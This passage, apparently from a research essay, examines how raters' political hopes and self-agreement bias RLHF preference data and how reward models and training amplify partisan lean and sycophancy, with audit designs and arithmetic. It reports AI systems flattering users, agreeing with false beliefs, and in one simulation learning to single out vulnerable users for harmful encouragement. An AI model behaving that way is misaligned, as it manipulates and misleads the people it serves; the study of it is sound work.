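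Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans. They saw pairs of answers to 30 political questions from 24 language models, without the models' names, and were mainly asked which way the answers leaned. This differs from asking which answer is better, because a rater who thinks an answer leans left may like it for that reason or in spite of it.

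On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. If people noticed slant only in answers they disliked, Democrats would have rated these answers as neutral. Party seems to have changed how much slant people perceived more than its direction, so a company that attributed Republican complaints to partisanship alone would be ignoring what many Democrats also saw.

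Participants also rated the quality of the answers. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in values, which seems the likelier explanation for many of these questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answers also came from different models and varied in more than their slant, so raters may have been responding to something else in them.

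In the same data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant, by a wide margin. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the new answers less biased and of higher quality. Raters from both parties may therefore push the reward model toward balance when they choose between a slanted answer and a balanced one, and their disagreement would matter mainly when both answers take a side. Taking a side is harder to avoid on a question like "Who will win the election?", because a useful forecast has to favour someone unless the race is even. Raters who dislike slant might prefer a forecast that hedges more than the evidence warrants, an error that both parties could share and that differs from desirability bias.

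Other research on AI answers has looked at agreement with the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters can prefer answers that agree with a user even when those answers aren't more truthful, as Naveed and Fain (2026) recount in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Sharma's group also built tests, still in use, for whether a model drops a correct answer when a user questions it and whether it praises work more when the user claims to have written it. Their finding made it plausible that raters teach models to be sycophantic, but it isn't evidence of desirability bias.

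In three later experiments with 3,285 participants in total, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) randomly assigned people to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them about politics. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to them more often. They also thought these chatbots were unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them were highly biased. Asking raters to mark down biased answers may therefore fail to remove partisan bias, since raters may mark down the answers that challenge them.

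The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested what people liked about agreement. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some chatbots offered facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated the participant or disagreed without giving any facts. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots mainly for the validation, but it was mainly the one-sided facts that made their attitudes more extreme. If raters mostly reward being told they are right, and care less about whether the facts favour their side, then their choices train sycophancy more than a partisan lean. This is only a hint, because enjoying an answer isn't the same as judging its quality.

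These results seem to conflict with Hall's, where people preferred neutral answers to answers slanted toward their own side, possibly because Hall's participants read answers to questions the researchers had chosen, while Rathje and colleagues' participants discussed their own opinions. A challenge to something you have just said is more personal than a slanted paragraph about the death penalty. This explanation would fit Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about author-coupled ratings.

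Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest that people penalize an AI for challenging them more than they reward it for flattering them. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary model. This may be because the ordinary model was already agreeable enough. On one benchmark it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the most sycophantic one.

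The accuracy-first version was also much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure, with 82% accuracy against 60% for the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on a separate set of test questions, and the participants who gave the ratings never saw those errors, so the ratings don't show that people prefer less accurate answers. Participants may have disliked the tone of an assistant told to point out problems in their reasoning.

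Personal conflicts are a closer test of desirability bias, because most people who describe a quarrel want to hear that they were in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Some read about a conflict in which most people thought the user was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either did or didn't take the user's side. Others recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both cases, people who got the supportive AI felt more in the right afterwards, and the effect was about twice as large for the written scenarios as for people's own conflicts. According to Naveed and Fain, people in such studies also trust and prefer the sycophantic answers. The published version of the 2025 paper adds that AI systems took the user's side in 51% of the online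 cases where the human consensus went against the user. However, people may also like a supportive answer because it is kind, so their preference can't be attributed to hope alone.

People can also learn from answers they would probably rate badly. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that searched either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and wrote from that side's point of view. Even a chatbot from the opposing side lowered people's trust in false headlines and raised their trust in true ones. A mismatch between the person's politics and the chatbot's made trust rise less only when the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline that was itself far from the person's politics. He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, not the quality of the chatbots' answers, so we don't know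 whether people would have rated the opposing chatbot lower. If so, preference data would make them look more partisan than their beliefs are. Wrong answers from the chatbots also changed people's minds, which is another reason to care about what reward models learn from raters.

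## Measuring the bias in a pool of raters

A company can run the missing experiment on its own raters by showing them mirrored pairs and comparing raters who hope for different outcomes. It will need to collect new data because existing datasets don't support this comparison. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't judge a shared set of answers. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), PRISM also doesn't record people's positions on political issues, and another dataset, Community Alignment, has no political prompts. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) recorded political affiliation, but its 100 raters judged how harmful 150 prompts were, not which answer was better.

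Stray and colleagues' own dataset comes closest. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 policy issues, then showed them one AI answer on each issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of answers written from the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people on that side and 0.48 among their opponents. For answers from the liberal side, the averages were 0.75 and 0.47. These gaps are probably larger than an audit of election forecasts would find, because people who approve of an answer they agree with on gun control may simply be expressing their values.

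### Building the pairs

The audit should use the same raters who produce the company's preference data, since a hired survey panel may have different hopes and habits. It should also use races close enough that an honest writer could argue that either side will win. In a lopsided race, one of the two forecasts has to be weak or misleading.

Both answers in a pair should follow one template, with the same length, number of polls and amount of hedging. To check the match, the company can replace the names and parties with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and ask a separate group which answer argues its case better. This check is imprecise, because even a perfectly matched pair will often split 100 judges as unevenly as 58 to 42. The company should therefore drop only the obvious mismatches and use the blind result for each remaining pair in the analysis. It should also ask supporters of each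 side whether their own side's answer makes a good case. Stray and colleagues raise this concern about their balanced answers, which gave each side one paragraph but could still have contained weaker arguments for one of them.

Invented candidates allow a better check. Half the raters see text 1 favour the Democrat and text 2 favour the Republican, and the other half see the same texts with the parties swapped. If text 1 is slightly better written, it helps both parties equally. But people care less about a candidate who doesn't exist, so this version may underestimate the bias.

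The prompts should be worded neutrally, because leading questions bring in sycophancy. A few pairs should have nothing to do with politics, such as two forecasts of next month's rainfall, to show how often raters just pick the first answer or the more confident one. Thaler included three politically neutral topics for comparison, and people's trust in messages about them fell between their trust in welcome and unwelcome political messages.

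Each rater should see the two answers in random order, with the company's usual question and rating screen. If the screen has no "equally good" button, it's worth adding one for a random half of the raters. A much smaller gap in that half would suggest that forced guesses produce much of the bias.

### Separating hope from expectation

Before the ratings, the company needs to ask each rater whom they want to win each race and how likely they think each candidate is to win. Party membership is a poor substitute for the first question, because a Republican may dislike his party's candidate. Many of Stray and colleagues' participants also held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, had little to do with the main liberal–conservative divide.

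These questions belong in a separate survey a few days before the rating task. Raters who answer them just before rating may guess what the audit is for, and if they answer afterwards, the forecasts they have just read may have changed what they expect.

The second question matters because most people expect the candidate they want to win. Suppose that hoping for the Democrat raises the log-odds of choosing the Democratic forecast by 0.2, expecting the Democrat to win raises them by 0.3, and hoping for or expecting the Republican lowers them by the same amounts. Four kinds of rater would then choose as follows:

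| Hopes for | Expects | Log-odds | Chooses the Democratic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrat | +0.5 | 62% |
| Democrat | Republican | −0.1 | 48% |
| Republican | Democrat | +0.1 | 52% |
| Republican | Republican | −0.5 | 38% |

If every rater in the pool expected the outcome they hoped for, the company would see 62% of the Democrat's supporters choose the Democratic forecast, compared with 38% of the Republican's supporters. Either hope or expectation alone could explain that gap. To separate the two, the company needs raters whose hopes and expectations differ. Among raters who all expect the Democrat to win, 62% of those who hope for it choose the Democratic forecast, compared with 52% of those who don't. Their expectations can't explain that 10-point difference. In Tappin and colleagues' 2016 experiment, the voters whose hopes and expectations differed were mostly Trump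 supporters. An audit can avoid this imbalance by using several races, with Democrats favoured in some and Republicans in others.

### Computing the gap and fitting a model

The first result is the partisan gap itself. A logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options, can then divide this gap among its possible causes:

log-odds of choosing the Democratic answer = a + b · hope + c · expectation + d · quality + e · position + rater + pair

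Hope is +1 for raters who want the Democrat to win, −1 for those who want the Republican to win and 0 for those with no preference. Expectation ranges from −1, for raters certain of a Republican win, to +1, for those certain of a Democratic win. Quality is the log-odds with which the blind judges preferred the Democratic answer, and position is +1 if that answer came first and −1 if it came second. The last two terms account for raters who lean one way for reasons the survey didn't measure and for pairs in which one answer has extra appeal.

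The estimate of desirability bias is b. If b is 0.2, then among raters who think the race is even and see two equally good answers, 55% of those hoping for the Democrat choose the Democratic forecast, as do 45% of those hoping for the Republican. Percentages alone can understate the bias when one answer is much better than the other. If the Democratic forecast were so much better that 90% of neutral raters chose it, the same b would give about 92% and 88%, a gap of less than 4 points instead of 10.

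Two papers have used models of this kind for related tasks, but neither measured what raters hoped was true. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) modelled individual ratings of fact-checking notes on X and tested whether raters' politics changed how they judged AI-written notes compared with human-written ones. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) included separate terms for the rater and the dialogue.

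Nobody assigns hopes at random, so b will include the effect of any other difference between the two groups, such as which pollsters they trust. Tappin and colleagues raised this objection to earlier experiments. As a partial check, the company could use Little and Nunnari's order test, putting the forecast's conclusion before the evidence for a random half of raters and after it for the rest. A larger gap when the conclusion comes first would suggest that hope affects how raters read the evidence. No difference would be less informative, because raters might read the evidence fairly and still choose the answer they like.

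### How many raters

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 55% and 45%, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of judgments in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

Smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect. A 5-point gap would take nearly 1,600 judgments per group.

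The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, which isn't true when one person makes 20 of them. A Democrat who chooses the Democratic forecast once is more likely than other Democrats to choose it again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, and the required number of judgments grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater. With 20 judgments each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the company needs about 760 judgments per group, or 38 raters. With five judgments each, it would need 94 raters but fewer judgments in total. With 100 each, it would need 24 raters, and at this ρ fewer than 20 would be too few however many judgments each made. Simulations in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) gave a similar result for ratings of machine-written summaries. With the number of judgments held constant, the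 chance of detecting a difference fell sharply when only a few people had made them.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and a company should replace it with an estimate from its own data. Raters who work for the same vendor or live in the same region may also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

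Thirty-eight raters per group can be too few for three other reasons. One is that not enough raters hope for one outcome but expect another. If they make up only 15% of an evenly split pool, hope and expectation have a correlation of 0.7, and separating their effects takes roughly twice as many raters, or about 75 per group.

Variation between the pairs also makes a partisan gap harder to detect. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* warns that conventional power calculations fail when the items vary as well as the people. Suppose the partisan gap averages 10 points but varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points. With only 20 pairs, the chance of detecting the average gap falls from 80% to about 53%, however carefully the company chose its raters. With 100 pairs, it is about 73%. Twenty judgments per rater are still enough, because each rater can see a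 different random selection of pairs.

Finally, an audit large enough to detect a gap may still measure it imprecisely. If the audit with 38 raters per group found a gap of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17. Narrowing it to 3 points either side would take about 206 raters per group. That is still a small study for a company that collects thousands of ratings a week, but many published evaluations are much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a major language-technology conference, three workers rating 100 items, would usually miss all but large differences. It recommends simulating the whole study beforehand, with realistic variation between raters and items, which is the best way to account for all these complications together.

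### Whether the ratings mean anything

A company can learn little from a partisan gap if raters would give different answers tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. A *constructed preference* is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater misreading the question. Only a *genuine preference* reflects a view the rater holds, even if weakly.

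They propose four checks for telling these apart:

- *Temporal consistency:* does the rater give the same item the same rating later?
- *Framing consistency:* does the rating survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- *Order consistency:* does it survive swapping the two answers?
- *Cross-item consistency:* does the rater take similar positions on different items about the same value?

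They applied the first check to PRISM and the second to PluriHarms. Both use 100-point scales, and scores at least 15 points apart counted as inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs of similar prompts, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

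The PRISM figure probably exaggerates the problem, because similar prompts often came with different answers, which may have deserved different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, only 65 involved the same answer, and only 44 involved the same answer from the same model. They classified these 44 by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. All the non-attitudes concerned greetings or plain facts. On political and moral questions, raters mostly seemed to be constructing a view as they went.

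Li and colleagues' best-known result, that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, also needs care. In the detailed analysis, they repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7%). The 18.6% figure is close to the sum of the two. They also measured inconsistency differently in this analysis, by how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme. They had chosen prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so some raters may have been classed as inconsistent just because they noticed the difference.

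Still, the first check is cheap and suits an audit. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But judging an individual rater takes 15 to 20 repeats, which at that rate requires almost 200 judgments or more. An audit with 20 judgments per rater can therefore measure only the consistency of the pool as a whole. Swapping the positions of the two answers in the repeats would also identify raters who always choose the one on the left.

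None of these checks detects desirability bias, because a rater who always picks his own side's forecast is consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could widen the partisan gap if those who remain have the firmest loyalties, so the company should compute the gap with and without the inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, at least, political affiliation did not predict inconsistency, so such a filter wouldn't obviously remove more people from one party than from the other.

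### Changes over time

The same rater may also judge differently from one week to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit framework is about lasting changes in a rater's mood, attention or self-control, which they call *rater state shifts*. They suspect that months of distressing work make raters prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. If so, this preference should grow as raters see more distressing material, and models trained on their ratings should be most reassuring when users are in distress.

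The protocol tests the models rather than the raters. It gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to every prompt. It then measures features such as how early an answer reassures the user and how much reassurance it gives before suggesting help. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether these measurements are reliable. The framework includes no measured effect of rater state, and testing the link between exposure and preference directly would require rater records that companies keep private.

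Partisan hopes may also change over time. A rater who barely thinks about an election in March may care a lot about it in October, so a spring audit could underestimate the bias in ratings collected that autumn. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's advice on timestamps is useful here. The company can repeat the same kinds of pairs every few weeks and look for sudden changes. Before attributing a change to partisan hopes, it should rule out other causes, such as new instructions, a new model or a different mix of prompts.

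### Missing data, suspicious raters and privacy

Many companies' existing records can't support this analysis. Without rater identifiers, a company can't connect a person's hopes to their choices or tell whether 20 judgments came from one person or from 20. And if it has no data on raters' politics, it can miss even a large partisan gap. If half the pool chooses the Democratic forecast 65% of the time and the other half chooses it 35% of the time, the overall rate is 50%, the same as in a pool with no bias.

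One workaround is to infer raters' politics from their past ratings, as X does for the people who rate its fact-checking notes. This is risky in an audit of bias, because if the company labels people Democrats for choosing Democratic-leaning answers, it will find a partisan gap that its own labels created. It would at least have to infer their politics from one set of ratings and measure the gap in another. Even then, it couldn't tell whether raters chose an answer because they hoped it was true or because they expected it to be.

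Raters who guess the purpose of the audit may try to look fair, which would make the measured bias smaller than the bias in their everyday work. Scattering the mirrored pairs among ordinary tasks makes them harder to notice. At the end, the company can ask raters what they thought the study was about and check whether the gap is smaller among those who guessed correctly. It should still tell raters in advance that some tasks are for research, and explain the details afterwards, particularly if it used invented polls.

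Raters may also reasonably fear losing work if they tell an employer whom they support. European data-protection law gives political opinions special protection. An outside researcher can hold the survey responses, link them to the ratings through random codes and give the company only group results. Raters should be free to skip the questions. If many do, the company should check whether their ratings differ from everyone else's, because people unwilling to reveal their politics may not be typical of the pool.

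## How biased ratings change the reward model and the trained model

Even with a 30-point partisan gap in the ratings, whether a chatbot will lean toward one party also depends on who the raters are, who wrote the prompts and how hard the company trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters.

### When one side outnumbers the other

Take two equally good forecasts, and suppose Democrats and Republicans each choose the congenial one 65% of the time. If Democrats supply 70% of the ratings, the share of comparisons that the Democratic forecast wins is

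0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56

A reward model that fits these choices scores the Democratic forecast higher by ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. Its training data doesn't include which choices came from Democrats. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context".

Policy training then magnifies the difference. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to

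π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model gives each forecast half the time and β is 5, training raises the odds of the Democratic forecast from 1 to about 3.3, so the trained model gives it about 77% of the time.

An inverse temperature of 5 is mild. Developers typically choose KL penalties that correspond to values between 10 and 100, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 10, the model would give the Democratic forecast 92% of the time, and at 100 almost always. With no penalty, the model would give only the majority's answer even if the majority were just 51%, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. Slocum and colleagues prove that Direct Preference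 Optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, though, so these percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Two common ways of cleaning up ratings can make the bias worse. One is majority voting, which many prominent systems apply before fitting the reward model, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). With five raters per pair, majority voting would raise the Democratic forecast's share from 56% to 61% in the ratings and from 77% to 91% in the trained model. Companies also drop raters who often disagree with the others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that this kind of quality control doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In this pool, it would mostly remove Republicans, who side with the majority on only 35% of these pairs.

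If the pool is half Democrats and half Republicans, and their hopes sway them equally, their biases cancel out. Each forecast wins half the comparisons, so the reward model scores the two equally and training has no difference to amplify. But if Republicans chose their congenial forecast only 60% of the time, the forecast congenial to Democrats would win 52.5% of comparisons, and the trained model would give it 62% of the time.

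Even when raters from the two sides are exactly balanced, their bias can change the model in another way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a third answer calls the race a toss-up. Raters prefer their own side's forecast to the toss-up answer 55% of the time, but prefer the toss-up answer to the other side's forecast 75% of the time. The toss-up answer then beats each forecast in 60% of comparisons. If the starting model gave all three answers equally often, training with β at 5 would raise the toss-up answer's share from a third to 79%. Halpern and colleagues explain that a standard reward model behaves much like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average performance against the others. The rule favours answers that few people strongly dislike, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Calling an even race a toss-up is fine, but a model trained this way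 may also do it when one candidate is well ahead.

### When raters judge answers to their own prompts

The biases don't cancel out when raters write their own prompts and the prompts reveal which party they support. A Democrat who asks, "The Democrats have this in the bag, don't they?" chooses the Democratic forecast 65% of the time, and a Republican who asks the opposite question chooses the Republican forecast equally often. Both groups favour the answer that agrees with the person asking. Because the reward model reads the prompt along with the answer, it can learn to score agreement 0.62 higher.

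| Ratings | Answer that gains | Share of choices | Score gap | Share after training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts, 70% Democrats | Democratic forecast | 56% | 0.24 | 77% |
| Neutral prompts, 50% Democrats | Neither | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Other people's leading prompts, 50% Democrats | Neither | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Raters' own leading prompts, any mix of parties | Forecast that agrees with the user | 65% | 0.62 | 96% |

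Balancing the pool therefore does nothing about the last case. The same problem can arise with less blunt prompts. If the wording let the reward model predict the user's side correctly 80% of the time, answers that agree with the apparent side would still win 59% of choices, and the trained model would agree with that side 86% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues call the underlying habit *self-agreement*, meaning that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. A rater who shares the user's mistake therefore tends to reward an answer that repeats it. Strictly, this is confirmation bias, but a rater who merely hoped the answer was true would choose it too, and the ratings would look the same. Shapira and colleagues' other explanation is that raters want to be kind to the user.

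Their author-coupling conjecture is based on self-agreement and remains untested. If kindness explains nearly everything, ratings from authors and from independent raters should produce similar reward models. A company could test this by having both groups rate the same pairs, then training one reward model on each set of ratings.

### Which leans training strengthens

The table assumes that all answers of one kind get the same score. Real scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues work out what happens then. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but their first theorem applies to any feature of an answer, including whether it forecasts a Democratic win. Let g be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. Then

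change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) and both quantities refer to the starting model's answers. Training makes the feature more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with the feature tend to carry more weight.

In the 70/30 pool, if the Republican forecast scores 0, the Democratic one scores 0.24. Their weights are 1 and 3.34, which average 2.17. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (3.34 − 1) = 0.585. Dividing it by the average weight gives 0.27, which is the rise from 50% to 77%.

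The factor 0.5 × 0.5 comes from the starting model giving each forecast half the time, and it shrinks as that split becomes more uneven. A model that already gave the Democratic forecast 99% of the time would move only to 99.7%, and one that gave it 1% of the time would move to about 3%. Biased ratings should therefore distort the model's forecasts most on close calls, where raters also seem most likely to rely on their hopes.

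Weak training makes a feature more common if answers with it have a higher average score than answers without it. When training is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 99% of answers that correct the user score 0 and the remaining 1% score 10. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.1, and training with β at 0.3 makes it more common. Stronger training, with β at 0.5, makes agreement less common because of the few corrections that score 10. An auditor who compares only average scores could wrongly predict that agreement would increase.

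### From raters' choices to average scores

The next step connects the average scores to the ratings. Shapira and colleagues define a *mixed pair* as one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing answers can't show whether raters prefer agreement, so only mixed pairs count. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

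B(x) = average of ln[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, B equals the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting answers. For raters with their own leading prompts, B is 0.62. Mirrored pairs would suit a partisan version of this measurement, because each pair contains one answer from each side.

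It may seem that B must be positive if agreeing answers win most mixed pairs, but log-odds give lopsided defeats a lot of weight. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are competent and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling nonsense that wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

In this example, very weak training would make the model agree with users slightly less, but only while the inverse temperature β is below about 0.1. That offers little reassurance in practice. At β = 5, a model that started by agreeing half the time would agree 87% of the time, because training would remove the nonsense and keep the competent agreement. To estimate the effect, a company should therefore look at how scores are spread within each group and use the β it trains with.

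When a pool of raters combines two partisan groups with different preferences, it can be impossible for a single set of scores to fit their choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the reward model gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average score. They also prove that this can't happen when B is large enough. If all the choice rates are between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, B has to exceed 0.22 for this guarantee to hold. A lean of 0.24 would be just above that threshold, and 0.62 would be well above it.

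Companies can also use a reward model without any further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The change in the feature is then

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of the answers matters. If every Democratic forecast scored even slightly above every Republican one, a system choosing the best of four would return a Republican forecast only when all four were Republican. It would return a Democratic one 94% of the time, whether the score gap was 0.24 or 0.02. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect.

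### What the experiment found

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on factual questions, mostly from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as the claim that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the model's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human preferences.

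A paper on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy found that reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favoured correction on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models tested, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The earlier *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) also found mixed effects when optimising against the reward model for Claude 2.

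The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. This is good evidence for one part of the mechanism, the effect of scores on behaviour. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before, though that comparison doesn't show which ratings were responsible.

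The score gaps are harder to interpret. The instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer, more confident or longer. The researchers did not control for these differences, so the reward models may have been rewarding style. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one where the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue.

The experiment shows that existing reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistake. It used no partisan forecasts and did not compare author-coupled ratings with independent ones, so it doesn't show that raters' political hopes caused this preference.

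### Simulated partisan users

The closest thing to a partisan test of author-coupled feedback used AI models in place of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created 12,800 political messages from four kinds of simulated user: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right. In one message, the user worries that schools rely too much on technology and asks, "Don't you think we need to focus more on these basic skills". A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best sixteenth of replies as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot directly on these, and repeated the process.

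The chatbot already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree more, even with extreme views. It learned to infer each user's opinion from the question and support it, which is consistent with the arithmetic for author-coupled ratings. But the researchers had assumed that all the political users would give exploitable feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback from real Democrats and Republicans would have the same effect.

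Another of their experiments shows why a majority of careful raters may not protect a model from a biased minority. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while behaving normally with the others. A small group of partisans could have a similar effect if their messages revealed who they were, because the model could learn to answer them differently instead of averaging their preferences with everyone else's.

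Newer work confirms that chatbots adjust to their users' politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reduced their liberal bias when the prompt identified the user as conservative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of a user's stated opinion from the effect of a political label alone, from which the model has to guess the opinion. When users gave both, the effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Neither result shows which training data caused the adjustment, and models could have learned political stereotypes before anyone rated their answers.

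### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during policy training. Their method subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. If all answers of each kind have the same score and the gap is 0.62, then λ is 0.62, and the model goes back to agreeing half the time. When correction already has the advantage, λ is zero. The researchers prove that, of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the ratings.

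The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion or an answer supports it through selective facts. The model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that limits agreement on average. Under that version, agreement could still rise on some topics as long as it fell on others.

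The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is hard to apply to election forecasts, because nobody knows before the election whether a user who expects a Democratic win is wrong. Penalising all agreement would push the model to contradict users who are right. A company could instead hold the share of forecasts that predict a Democratic win at its starting level, but this would be a mistake if the starting model was biased or if good evidence in the ratings should have changed its forecasts.

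Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides more recent evidence. Its reward model gives a separate weight to each behaviour on a list. It was fitted to preferences from Gemma, an AI model following written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet it gave sycophancy a positive weight. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, all three models they trained became less sensitive to whether a user had said they liked or disliked a text, including on types of text left out of training.

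This suggests that a penalty can work when the behaviour is easy to name and measure. But an AI judge with written rules still produced preferences that rewarded sycophancy here, which complicates Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback from AI or written rules could avoid raters' biases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The chatbot told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

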